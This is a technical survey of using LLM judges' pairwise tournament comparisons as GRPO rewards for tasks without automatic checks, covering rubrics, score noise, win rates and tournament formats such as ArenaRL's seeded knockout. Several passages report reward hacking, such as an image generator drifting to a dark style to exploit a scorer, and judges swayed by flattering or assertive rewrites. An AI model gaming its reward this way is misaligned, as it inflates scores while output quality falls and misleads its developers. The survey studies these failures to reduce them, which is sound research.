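# Pairwise tournament comparisons as reward signals for generation tasks without automatic checks

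## Training and selecting generators when no automatic check exists

A language model with web search can write several drafts of the same research report, some better than others. Reinforcement learning can use these differences to improve the model by making good outputs more likely and bad ones less likely, but it needs a numerical reward for each draft. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searched the web, read pages and wrote eight drafts for each research prompt. They had no reference answer and no automatic metric they could trust, so they ran a tournament in which a second model compared drafts written for the same prompt. Each draft's record of wins became its reward. A tournament of this kind can also select the draft that a user receives.

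### What a program can check

Rewards are much easier to assign in mathematics. If the answer to a problem is 42, a program can check the last line of each attempt and reward those that have 42 there. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this approach. A checking function replaces the learned scorer of earlier methods, and an output gets a fixed reward if it passes and zero if it fails. The same approach works for code, with unit tests as the check.

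A task is non-verifiable when no program can check whether an output is correct or good. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives travel planning as an example. There is rarely one best itinerary, and a plan's quality depends on how sound its reasoning is, how well it fits the traveller's wishes and how useful it would be in practice. Parts of such a task may still be checkable. A program can compare an itinerary's total cost with the budget, and Yang and colleagues give each draft one point for keeping to the required format, in addition to its tournament reward. But no such check measures the overall quality of the plan or report, which is what the user mostly cares about.

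Tasks without automatic checks make up a large part of what people want from language models. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), contractors sorted the prompts in the training data, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. About 57 percent were open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18 percent were classification or question answering. Those figures are old and describe one company's users. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading by written criteria, makes the stronger claim that programs can't check the vast majority of real-world tasks.

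### Policy, group, judge and rubric

The policy is the model being trained. A group is the set of outputs, or rollouts, that the policy samples for one prompt in one training step. A judge is a model that scores or compares outputs. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Their judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is from the same family and about ten times as large.

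Judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form, in which each criterion has a weight, positive for things the answer should do and negative for things it should avoid. For a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, one criterion, with a weight of +9, is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the program adds the weights of the met ones and divides by the sum of all the positive weights. If a rubric has weights of +9, +4 and −3, and an answer meets the first and last criteria, its score is (9 − 3) / 13, or about 0.46.

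A score like this depends entirely on what the rubric lists. Rezaei and colleagues give two answers to the carbon dioxide question that both mention milky limewater, though one also includes a true but unnecessary remark about solubility. If the limewater criterion is the only one in the rubric, both get full marks.

The same rubric can be used to judge outputs one at a time, in pairs, or as a group. In pointwise judging, the judge sees one output per message and scores it. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) asked the judge for a score from 1 to 10 and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. A judge that assigns 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8 therefore gives a score of 7.4. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two outputs for the same prompt in one message and either chooses one or, as in *ArenaRL*, scores each separately.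 In listwise judging, the judge sees the whole group in one message and either picks the best output or ranks them all.

In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, a study of judges for generated images, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) count the messages needed to judge a group of eight. Pointwise judging takes eight messages and listwise judging takes one. Pairwise judging takes 28 if the judge sees each pair once, and 56 if it sees each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues used an intermediate form in one version of their tournament, where the judge read four drafts at a time and passed two to the next round.

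### From rewards to an update

Whichever way the judge works, the training method needs one number per output. The method in most of the work discussed here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforces an output according to how far it beats the prediction. GRPO drops the extra network and uses the average reward of the group as the expectation. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

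Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. When the reward judges the output as a whole, every token in the output gets this same advantage. The update makes the tokens of an output more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to its size. Two brakes limit the change. GRPO clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to move far on the strength of one batch, and it charges a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model.

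For example, four drafts with scores of 9, 7, 6 and 6 out of ten have a mean score of 7 and differ from it by +2, 0, −1 and −1. The squares of these differences sum to 6. The formula in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) divides this sum by the number of drafts, which gives a variance of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.22.

| Draft | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
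| 1 | 9 | +2 | +1.63 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | −1 | −0.82 |
| 4 | 6 | −1 | −0.82 |

The draft with a 7 has no influence on the direction of the update, although in a weaker group the same score would have earned it a push upwards. Scores of 5, 3, 2 and 2 would give the same four advantages, because subtracting the mean removes the general level of the scores. So would 7.2, 7.0, 6.9 and 6.9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes their spread. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the match is very slightly inexact.)

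Ties matter for the same reason. If all outputs in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. *RePO* (2025) describes this as common when prompts are too easy or too hard. Partial ties also weaken the signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of eight in which six outputs score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, so 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied. The formula gives each of the top six an advantage of about +0.47, the output that scored 0.6 an advantage of −0.28, and the last −2.56. These advantages train the policy to avoid the last output but give it no information about which of the six was best.

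GRPO uses only each output's standing within its group, not the reward's absolute value. *DeepSeekMath* presents this as a good fit for the learned scorers of the time, because they were trained on comparisons between outputs for the same question.

### Comparisons as data for a scorer

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught simulated robots and Atari-playing programs from human opinion. Training of this kind takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to reward all of it would have cost far too much. They instead showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Then they fitted a reward function to the choices. The function assigns each clip a total reward R, and the fit assumes that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

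exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

so that a wider gap in reward means a surer preference. The policy trained on the fitted function, and people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of its interactions with the environment.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts and released a dataset of almost 65,000 comparisons. They collected the comparisons in large batches and retrained their models between batches. Ouyang and colleagues sped up collection by having people rank four to nine outputs at a time. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine outputs yield 36. Most of the outputs came from earlier models trained on human demonstrations, and some came from policies being trained with reinforcement learning. These methods are known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In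 all of these projects, people compared outputs with each other, but the resulting scorer rated each output separately.

Lee and colleagues used a language model instead of people to compare summaries. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those of a baseline without reinforcement learning 71 percent of the time, against 73 percent for a policy trained on human comparisons, a difference that was not statistically significant. The scorer fitted to the comparisons goes stale during training because it learns from the initial policy's outputs, and the policy's later outputs resemble those less and less. Fitting a new scorer periodically would help, but it takes time. Lee and colleagues instead had the language model score each summary directly from 1 to 10 during training, which requires neither a fitted scorer nor comparisons. Evaluators preferred the summaries from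 this method to the baseline's 74 percent of the time.

A tournament among the policy's current outputs also uses the judge directly, but returns to comparing outputs. Christiano and colleagues had people compare recent behaviour too, but used their answers to fit a reward function. In a tournament, the match results go straight into the advantage formula, so there is no fitted scorer to become outdated. However, the judge has to compare new outputs at every training step, whereas a fitted scorer uses a fixed stock of comparisons for the whole run. A scorer can also rate a single draft on a new prompt, while a tournament needs at least two drafts and shows only how they did against each other. Because the opposition changes as the policy does, Yang and colleagues did not read the reward curve as a sign of convergence and measured the policy on a separate benchmark.

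### Rewarding a group and choosing one output

In training, a tournament has to give every output in the group a reward, because the model learns from bad outputs as well as good ones. Tournaments can also be used for best-of-N selection, in which a program samples N outputs from a model and delivers the one judged best, without changing the model. Selection only requires finding the top output. A knockout, where the loser of each match drops out, can do this with few comparisons, though it leaves the order of the early losers mostly unknown.

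Chang and colleagues use the same judge for training and selection, but with slightly different scoring rules. In training, each image earns one point for every rival it beats and half a point for every tie. For selection, they first discard certain beaten candidates and count points only among the rest.

Training requires judging only up front, after which the improved model answers each request with a single sample. Selection requires generating and judging N samples for every request. A bias in the judge can spoil a single output during selection, but during training it enters the policy's weights and affects everything the policy writes later.

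Selection can improve answers without a tournament. Zhang, Li and colleagues sampled between 4 and 40 answers to medical and scientific questions from fixed-weight models, had a judge score each answer separately, and kept the highest scorer. On average, the kept answer beat a single sample by 7.8 points with 4 candidates and by 17.2 points with 40. The final grader was a language model, so the gains are measured by its scores. Still, they provide a baseline for any method that adds pairwise matches.

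The same study gives a reason to test a judge as a source of rewards separately from testing its accuracy. It compared judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10 with judges that answered only true or false. The ratings were no more accurate overall, but policies trained on them did better in a modest majority of comparisons (10 of 16). A plausible cause is the effect of ties in the advantage formula, since the finer scale left fewer outputs tied in all eight training settings.

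## The argument for comparing outputs instead of scoring them

Comparing every pair in a group takes far more messages than scoring each output once. The case for the extra work rests on three premises:

1. Group-based training, such as GRPO, needs only the differences between the outputs in a group.
2. When outputs are similar, a judge's individual scores bunch together, and the noise in them is as large as the real differences.
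3. The same judge separates close outputs better when it sees them side by side.

If all three hold, comparing loses nothing that training needs and gives a cleaner reward.

### What group-based training needs

GRPO ignores the average and overall spread of a group's scores, but it uses the relative sizes of the gaps between them, which win rates discard. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) proves that win rates from error-free comparisons stay the same under any change to the scores that preserves their order.

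Take the four drafts that scored 9, 7, 6 and 6, and suppose the second had scored 6.1 instead.

| Scores | Advantages from scores | Win rates | Advantages from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 6, 6 | +1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 | 1, 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | +1.41, +0.47, −0.94, −0.94 |
| 9, 6.1, 6, 6 | +1.73, −0.53, −0.60, −0.60 | 1, 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | +1.41, +0.47, −0.94, −0.94 |

The second draft goes from neutral to discouraged under scores, but gets the same encouragement in both cases under win rates. Tournaments therefore depend on the order of the outputs being enough to set the reward, which is a stronger claim than the premise.

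Yu tested that claim on simulated control tasks, where a program can compute the true return and derive perfect comparisons from it. This separates the effect of discarding the size of the gaps between returns from that of a judge's mistakes. Yu found no significant difference on any of four tasks between policies trained on comparisons and policies trained with GRPO on the returns themselves. But results varied so much between runs that Yu could establish equivalence (to within 10 percent) on only one task, landing a simulated spacecraft. On a task with a running robot, PPO with ordinary rewards scored about three times as high as policies trained on comparisons, though GRPO also scored far below PPO.

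The size of the gap between scores matters most when an option usually wins but occasionally fails badly. In Yu's example, one action always earns 0, while another earns 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The second action wins 90% of its matches despite averaging −1.1, so training on comparisons favours it. GRPO also favoured it in all 20 of Yu's runs, because dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks rare large losses too. Replacing GRPO with comparisons therefore loses little in this case.

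### How noisy individual scores are

To measure score noise for *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues had the judge score once each output in a group that their policy produced for one example query during training. They used the standard deviation of those scores to measure the spread within the group. Then they had the judge score the same outputs many more times to measure how much the score of an unchanged output varies. This noise was comparable to the spread. They attribute this to outputs becoming more alike as the policy improves, so that their scores fall within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1, while randomness in the judge's text generation keeps changing them.

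This is worse than it sounds, because the observed spread in a single round of scores already includes the noise. If errors are independent of quality, their variances add. Noise with a standard deviation 80% as large as the observed spread would therefore account for 64% of the variance, leaving 36% for real differences. With normally distributed qualities and errors, such scores put about 70% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. One query can't show how common this is.

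Dividing by a small standard deviation then makes the noise look like signal. Suppose four itineraries are equally good and the judge gives them 0.86, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.84. The standard deviation is about 0.007, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A group with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 gets the same advantages, so noise in the scores changes the policy as much as a large difference in quality does. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in their paper on *Pref-GRPO*, a method for training image generators, call this an "illusory advantage". They show that the update contains the factor 1/σ, where σ is the group's standard deviation, so halving σ doubles the weight of any given score difference.

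But win rates go through the same formula. If a judge has to pick a winner in every match between those four equal itineraries, and its verdicts happen to form a consistent ranking, the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The advantages are then +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, again with no real difference between the itineraries. The formula still enlarges noise, so comparing outputs helps only if the verdicts are more accurate than the scores, or if the judge declares a tie when outputs are equally good.

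Bunching also depends on the scorer. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses probes as scorers. These are small classifiers that read a language model's internal state and estimate the probability that an answer meets a criterion. A probe on a model with 8 billion parameters matched the labels of GPT-4o, the reference judge, slightly better than a probe on a model with 1.7 billion (0.864 against 0.835, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the policy trained with the larger probe reached a rubric score of only 0.506, against 0.643 with the smaller one. In the eight groups of four answers that the researchers inspected, the larger probe gave all four answers nearly the same reward, while the smaller probe's rewards varied more. So an accurate scorer can be a poor source of rewards, much as the argument predicts, but here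 using a different scorer was enough to fix the problem.

Another remedy is to average repeated scores. Averaging four independent scores per output halves the random noise. For a group of eight, this takes 32 messages, about as many as a round robin, so a fair test of comparing against scoring would allow both the same number of messages. Averaging does not reduce a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

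*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) measured noise under both approaches by judging the same responses repeatedly. The average variance of a response's reward was 0.026 when the judge scored responses separately and 0.016 when it ranked them together, a fall of 37.6%. The ranking was listwise rather than pairwise, and the size of the fall depends partly on how the method converts ranks to rewards, since a narrower range of rewards would also lower the variance. Lower variance also does not necessarily mean that the rewards are more accurate.

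### Whether the same judge compares better than it scores

Yu tested accuracy directly. Two Google language models, Gemini Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini Flash, read short descriptions of simulated landings, scored each one from 0 to 10, compared them in pairs, and ranked whole groups. Yu then checked how often each method put two landings in the order of their true returns, counting a tie as half right.

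| Judge | Scoring each | Comparing two | Ranking the group | Pairs tied on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 50% |

Comparing outputs did better than scoring them, by about 8 points for Flash-Lite and 10 for Flash. Much of the gap comes from tied scores. Flash gave a 9 to 731 of the 2,046 descriptions and a 0 to another 274. When its scores differed, they put about 61% of pairs in the right order. A finer scale or the probability-weighted scores that Lee and colleagues used might close some of the gap.

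Comparing was 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring on clearly different landings, but every method was close to chance on nearly equal ones. This is awkward for the argument, because comparing is supposed to help with close outputs. Descriptions of landings are very different from research reports, though, so the pattern may not carry over unchanged.

The same weakness appeared in training. Yu added a requirement that the spacecraft finish on the left half of the landing pad, and trained policies on Flash-Lite's rankings alone. In all five runs the policy learned to finish on the left, and did so in 99% of the episodes that didn't end in a crash. But it landed in only 27% of episodes, compared with 92% when trained on perfect comparisons. Early in training nearly every attempt crashes, and the judge ordered similar crashes correctly only 53% of the time.

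### Turning scores into win rates without any comparing

A tournament has the judge compare outputs side by side, and it also replaces scores with win rates in the training formula. The second change doesn't require matches. A program can take eight individual scores, calculate the share of rivals each output outscored, and use that share as the reward.

Wang and colleagues ran this control on FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator. When they trained it on scores from the model UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. This is reward hacking, in which a policy gets higher rewards by exploiting a flaw in the judge while the quality of its outputs falls. They then converted the same model's scores into win rates, and the drift became much weaker. Finally, they used a judge that compared the images directly. The benchmarks UniGenBench and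 GenEval measure how faithfully the images follow their prompts.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| The same scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 |

A large part of the reduction in reward hacking therefore came without a judge comparing outputs, though the reason is less clear. Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to the enlargement of tiny score gaps, but win rates enlarge them too, since a lead of 0.001 counts as a full win. A more likely explanation is that win rates limit the reward for an unusually high score. If one of eight images scores far above seven others that score almost alike, its advantage is about 2.65 with scores and 1.53 with win rates. An image that scores high by triggering a flaw in the scorer is then reinforced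 less.

Direct comparison improved the UniGenBench result by 5.84 points over scores, but the conversion to win rates accounts for only 0.70 of them. The other 5.14 came from switching to a judge that compares images. That judge, UnifiedReward-Think, was a different model from the scorer, so the gain may come from comparing or simply from a better judge. Testing UnifiedReward-Think on scoring single images would help separate the two explanations. The training results in *ArenaRL* are ambiguous in a similar way. The scoring baselines used the same judge models and rubrics as the tournament, but they judged only the final answer, while the tournament's judge also saw the reasoning and tool calls behind it.

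Comparisons can also improve a scorer before the policy is trained. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) adds pairs to the training data of a small judge that later scores outputs one at a time. For each item, the method generates a second response that should get the opposite label. The resulting judge beat Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had no such training, by 11.8 points on the test set. For image generation, *Think Before You Score* (2026) also trains its scorer on pairs and uses individual scores as the reward, partly because repeated verdicts on the same pair can contradict each other and give the policy conflicting rewards. If this approach works widely, it provides much of the benefit of comparing outputs without a tournament at every training step.

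### Comparisons notice the wrong things too

A judge that detects small differences will also detect ones that don't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two chatbot answers a judge preferred. They then had a model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content, and had the pair judged again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers, and in 9% when it scored them separately. All three kinds of rewrite worked about equally well. Using a larger judge didn't lower the flip rate for comparisons, which was 33% with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters and 38% with one of 70 billion.

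In another experiment, some answers followed every formatting instruction and others broke one, two or three. When neither answer had been made assertive, scoring and comparing both identified the better one well, especially if the worse one broke several instructions. When the worse answer had an assertive tone, comparisons became much less accurate, particularly if it broke only one or two instructions, while scores stayed about as accurate as before. On pairs that followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave equal scores 85 to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of comparisons. In a training run, picking a winner between such equally good answers would reward assertiveness at every step.

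A low flip rate can be a sign of insensitivity, because a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip. Insensitivity could explain the 9%, but it can't explain the formatting experiment, where the scores reflected real faults and were unaffected by tone.

A better defense of comparison is that all four judges were open models that gave their verdicts without reasoning first. A judge that works through the instructions before choosing may be harder to distract. The evidence does suggest that comparison alone offers no protection. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a policy trained with a pairwise judge that did not reason still showed severe reward hacking.

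Equal scores are also a problem because they give the policy no signal about which output is better. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains models to use tools safely, gives the example of two acceptable runs, only one of which bases its answer on what the tools returned. A judge that compares the runs can reward that one for a difference that can be missed when each run is labeled separately.

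Mistakes on nearly equal outputs may do little harm if they depend only on how close the two outputs are. Yu proves that such errors, when concentrated near ties, leave the expected direction of the update intact. In the landing task, flipping about a quarter of the comparisons at random cut the final return from 262 to 70, while flipping the same share mostly among near-ties cut it only to 258. This doesn't answer the objection from Tripathi and colleagues. A judge that prefers assertive writing favors the more assertive output in every close match, so its errors add up over training instead of cancelling out.

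### Whether scores carry more information

Xie and colleagues object to comparisons on more general grounds. If a judge marks each criterion in a rubric as met or unmet, a program can decide every match by adding up the weights of the criteria each answer met and comparing the totals. But the result of a match cannot be converted back into marks on each criterion. For example, if one criterion asks for the right final answer and another for the reasoning behind it, knowing only that answer A beat answer B does not show which of the two A met. On this view, comparing answers takes more resources and provides less information.

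They also tested whether scoring answers separately can reproduce pairwise orderings. Scores from their 1.7-billion-parameter probe agreed with GPT-4o's ordering on 92% of pairs in one dataset and 89% in another. Rubric-RM, a model built to compare answers under a rubric, agreed on 58% and 67% at best, even when they left out replies that their program couldn't read. The test favours the probe, which was trained on GPT-4o's labels, but it still shows that a well-trained scorer can order pairs reliably.

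In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) found that people were more accurate in all seven tasks when they compared quantities than when they estimated them, and also faster. This bears on an older form of the objection, from information theory. The data-processing inequality holds that processing data cannot add information to it, and anyone can turn scores into an order, so the order seems bound to contain less information than the scores. In each task, 100 online workers either estimated quantities directly or judged which of two was larger. For distances between cities, the workers who compared were wrong 17% of the time, while the estimates put 46% of pairs in the wrong order. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 6% and 18%.

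Shah and colleagues conclude that the inequality does not apply, because people do not compare items by scoring each one and then checking which score is higher. A comparison is a separate measurement with its own errors. Yu's results suggest the same is true of language models, since half of the pairs tied on Flash's scores but fewer than 3% tied in its rankings. Xie and colleagues are right that correct labels for each criterion determine the winner under the rubric, but whether a judge's actual labels identify that winner depends on its errors.

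The human evidence is weakest for the most relevant of the seven tasks, evaluating advertising taglines, which is the closest to judging written work. There was no right answer, so Shah and colleagues measured how often the workers disagreed with each other. They disagreed 29% of the time when comparing taglines and 31% of the time when rating them.

The extra detail in the labels also has limited value during training, because GRPO, as Xie and colleagues use it, receives one number per answer, so the program adds the criteria together before the update. The labels remain useful for finding a policy's weaknesses and for changing the weights. But they can't separate two answers that meet the same criteria, like the two about limewater, even if one is much better.

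Shah and colleagues also worked out when comparing items should be more accurate than scoring them. With n judgements spread evenly over d items, the expected squared error per item is dσ²/n for scores, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one score. The error for comparisons also shrinks as 1/n, but it depends on the noise in a comparison and on how far apart the items are. Comparing is therefore more accurate only when its noise is low enough, and their bounds are too loose to give a universal threshold. They advise measuring the noise of both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing. For a non-verifiable task, the nearest substitute for those items is a sample that people have judged.

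## Tournament formats and what they cost

Eight outputs form 28 pairs, and sixteen form 120. For each pair, the judge has to read two complete outputs, which can be many pages long in a research task. The tournament format determines which pairs the judge compares, so it determines most of the amount of judging and limits how much of the outputs' true order can be recovered from the results.

### Formats with a fixed list of matches

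A round robin compares every pair of outputs once, so N outputs need N(N − 1)/2 matches. Each output meets all the others, so none can benefit from being drawn against weak opponents. But doubling the number of outputs roughly quadruples the number of matches.

Outputs can also face the same opponent in fewer matches if one of them serves as an anchor and the rest are each compared with it, which takes N − 1 matches. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes both formats as ways to produce training rewards, and argues that a shared opponent gives more consistent rewards than a similar number of random pairs. However, the other outputs are never compared with each other, so if the judge only names winners, the results show which outputs beat the anchor but don't rank the outputs within either group. If the judge also scores both outputs in each match, a program can sort by score,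 but scores from different matches come from separate messages, which brings back some of the noise of pointwise scoring. The anchor can also come from outside the group, and then all N outputs are compared with it.

A circular schedule places N outputs in a ring and compares each one with the next. This takes N matches, but each output plays in only two, so its record depends heavily on its neighbours. If the order is random and the judge never errs, a third of the outputs beat both neighbours on average. In a group of sixteen, about five would tie for first place.

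### Formats that depend on earlier results

A knockout eliminates one output per match until one remains, so a bracket of N outputs takes N − 1 matches. With eight outputs, there are four matches in the first round, two in the second and one final. An unlucky draw can pair the two best outputs in the first round, in which case one of them is eliminated as early as the weakest output.

A seeded knockout uses a preliminary ranking to keep strong outputs apart in the early rounds. In *ArenaRL*, that ranking comes from N − 1 matches against an anchor. The knockout itself takes another N − 1, for a total of 2N − 2.

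In double elimination, an output that loses in the main bracket moves to a second bracket and leaves the tournament only after a second defeat. Each match produces one defeat, and every output except the champion must lose twice, so the total is again 2N − 2 matches, or 2N − 1 if the champion loses once.

The Swiss system eliminates no outputs, and each round pairs those with equal or similar records. According to *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026), Julius Müller, a Swiss teacher, proposed it for ranking many players in few rounds, and it was first used in 1895. With eight outputs and three rounds, one output finishes with three wins, three with two, three with one, and one with none. A common tie-breaker is the Buchholz score, the total wins of an output's opponents. A tournament with log₂ N rounds of N/2 matches each takes (N/2) log₂ N matches in total.

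| Format | Matches for N outputs | N = 8 | N = 16 | Successive rounds (N = 8, N = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 1, 1 |
| Anchor from the group | N − 1 | 7 | 15 | 1, 1 |
| Circular | N | 8 | 16 | 1, 1 |
| Knockout | N − 1 | 7 | 15 | 3, 4 |
| Seeded knockout | 2N − 2 | 14 | 30 | 4, 5 |
| Double elimination | 2N − 2 | 14 | 30 | 6, 8 |
| Swiss | (N/2) log₂ N | 12 | 32 | 3, 4 |

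Showing the judge each pair in both orders doubles every match count in the table but adds no rounds, because both messages can be sent at once. The number of rounds affects the waiting time. With enough computers, all 120 matches of a round robin can run at the same time, while the final of a knockout can't start until the semi-finals finish. When computers are scarce, the total number of matches also affects the waiting time.

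### How ArenaRL runs a tournament

In *ArenaRL* (January 2026), Zhang and colleagues trained agents, language models that call tools over several steps, on two sets of tasks. In the travel tasks, the agent plans day trips, multi-day trips and routes through several given stops, compares means of transport, and searches for nearby places. It can look up places and routes through Amap, Alibaba's map service, while a language model simulates flight and train listings. In the research tasks, the agent searches the web and writes a report, outline or explanation based on what it finds. Training started from Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 8-billion-parameter model, which first learned to imitate about 2,600 example runs for each set of tasks.

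The judge, a larger model named Qwen3-Max, compares trajectories, which are records of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer in a run. The judge uses a rubric to check whether the reasoning is consistent, the tool calls are precise and the answer is reliable. Zhang and colleagues define the judge's input without the tools' outputs, which would make it hard to check a train price in the answer against the listing the agent saw. The judge scores both trajectories, then scores them again in reverse order. The trajectory with the higher total score wins.

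One member of each group is the anchor. The policy produces it by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token, so the anchor shows roughly what the policy does by default. The policy samples the other outputs with some randomness to get variety. The seeded knockout then works as follows for a group of eight:

1. The judge compares each of the seven sampled trajectories with the anchor. A sampled trajectory's seeding score is its score in that match, and the anchor's is the average of its seven scores.
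2. The program ranks all eight by seeding score and pairs first with eighth, second with seventh, third with sixth and fourth with fifth. It places the first and second seeds in opposite halves of the bracket, so they can meet only in the final.
3. The judge decides the seven knockout matches.
4. The program ranks the trajectories by how far they got. Among those that went out in the same round, the one with the higher accumulated score ranks higher.
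5. The ranks become evenly spaced rewards from 1 for the champion to 0 for the last, and the rewards go into the usual advantage formula.

The bracket does not rank trajectories that lose in the same round. Four of the eight lose in the first round and two in the second, which leaves 7 of the 28 pairs unsorted. The fourth step orders these pairs by accumulated score, even though the trajectories earned their scores against different opponents. The anchor's first knockout match repeats a pairing from the seeding phase, so the 14 matches cover at most 13 different pairs.

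### The comparison of five formats

To choose a format, Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on the travel tasks with each of five formats, using groups of eight. They compared the trained agents' answers to 250 test queries with reference answers from strong commercial models. Two judges, Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet, picked the better answer in each pair. The win rate is the share of untied comparisons that the trained agent won, averaged over the two judges.

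| Training | Matches per group of 8 | Mean win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | none | 16.4 |
| Anchor | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5 |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9 |

All five formats improved the policy a lot. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout is nearly as accurate as a round robin, and that its number of comparisons grows only linearly with group size. They attribute the weaker results of the Swiss system and double elimination to the lack of a good initial ranking or too few comparisons.

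The differences between formats are less certain than the gain over imitation. With 250 queries, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of up to about 3 points, not counting variation between training runs. The seeded knockout differs from the round robin by 0.4 points and from double elimination by 2.3 points, both within this error.

The seeded knockout's whole lead over Swiss and the anchor, which take less compute, comes from one kind of task, searches for nearby places, with 50 test queries. On those searches, the seeded knockout won 69.9% and the round robin 66.3%, against 43.0% for Swiss and 41.3% for the anchor. On the other four tasks together, the averages were 23.2% for the seeded knockout, 24.5% for the round robin, 24.6% for Swiss and 24.4% for the anchor. The lead could be a real effect of the format, but one lucky training run could also produce it.

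The experiment also measured the trained policy, not the rankings. A direct test of the rankings would run all five formats on the same groups and check how often each agrees with the round robin. The formats differ in more than their pairings. The Swiss ranking used only wins and Buchholz scores, while the seeded knockout also used the judge's numerical scores to rank outputs eliminated in the same round. If the seeded knockout is better, those scores may be part of the reason.

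The number of matches in a seeded knockout grows linearly with group size, but for eight outputs it still needs 14 matches, half the round robin's 28. The Swiss system needs only 12 at that size, even though its match count grows faster. The knockout saves more in larger groups, needing 30 matches instead of 120 for sixteen outputs and 62 instead of 496 for thirty-two. Zhang and colleagues compared the formats only at eight outputs, where the knockout saves the least. Whether it performs about as well as a round robin with sixteen outputs is an open question.

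Swiss tournaments have done better in other settings. *HumorRank* (2026) ranked nine language models by their jokes and measured how well two judge models agreed on the ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was 0.889 with all 36 pairs, 0.861 with a three-round Swiss schedule of 12 pairs, and 0.806 with a two-round schedule of 8. In *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks models on their skill as therapists, four Swiss rounds gave rankings highly consistent with a round robin at about half the cost. But a leaderboard like *HumorRank*'s combines results from many prompts, so unlucky pairings on one prompt have little effect on the ranking. In training, each group gets only one tournament, and its results are used immediately as rewards.

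*WATERFALL* (2026), a system that designs reward functions automatically, compared a Swiss tournament with a round robin and with king of the hill, in which the current winner meets one challenger after another. After 10 million training steps, Swiss picked the same top three candidates as the round robin. King of the hill used fewer resources per assessment than Swiss but more in total, because it needed six assessments and 50 million steps before the system stopped, while Swiss needed two and 10 million. King of the hill also produced a weaker policy.

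### Why one format has two scores

*ArenaRL* reports a 41.8% win rate for the seeded knockout on the travel tasks in its main results, up from 32.5% in its comparison of formats. The method and the test are the same, but the main experiment used sixteen outputs per group instead of eight. The win rate rose steadily with group size, starting at 20.8% with two outputs. On one-day outings it rose from 34.9% with eight outputs to 58.0% with sixteen. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to the wider range of outputs in larger groups, which makes a group more likely to contain an excellent one for the policy to learn from.

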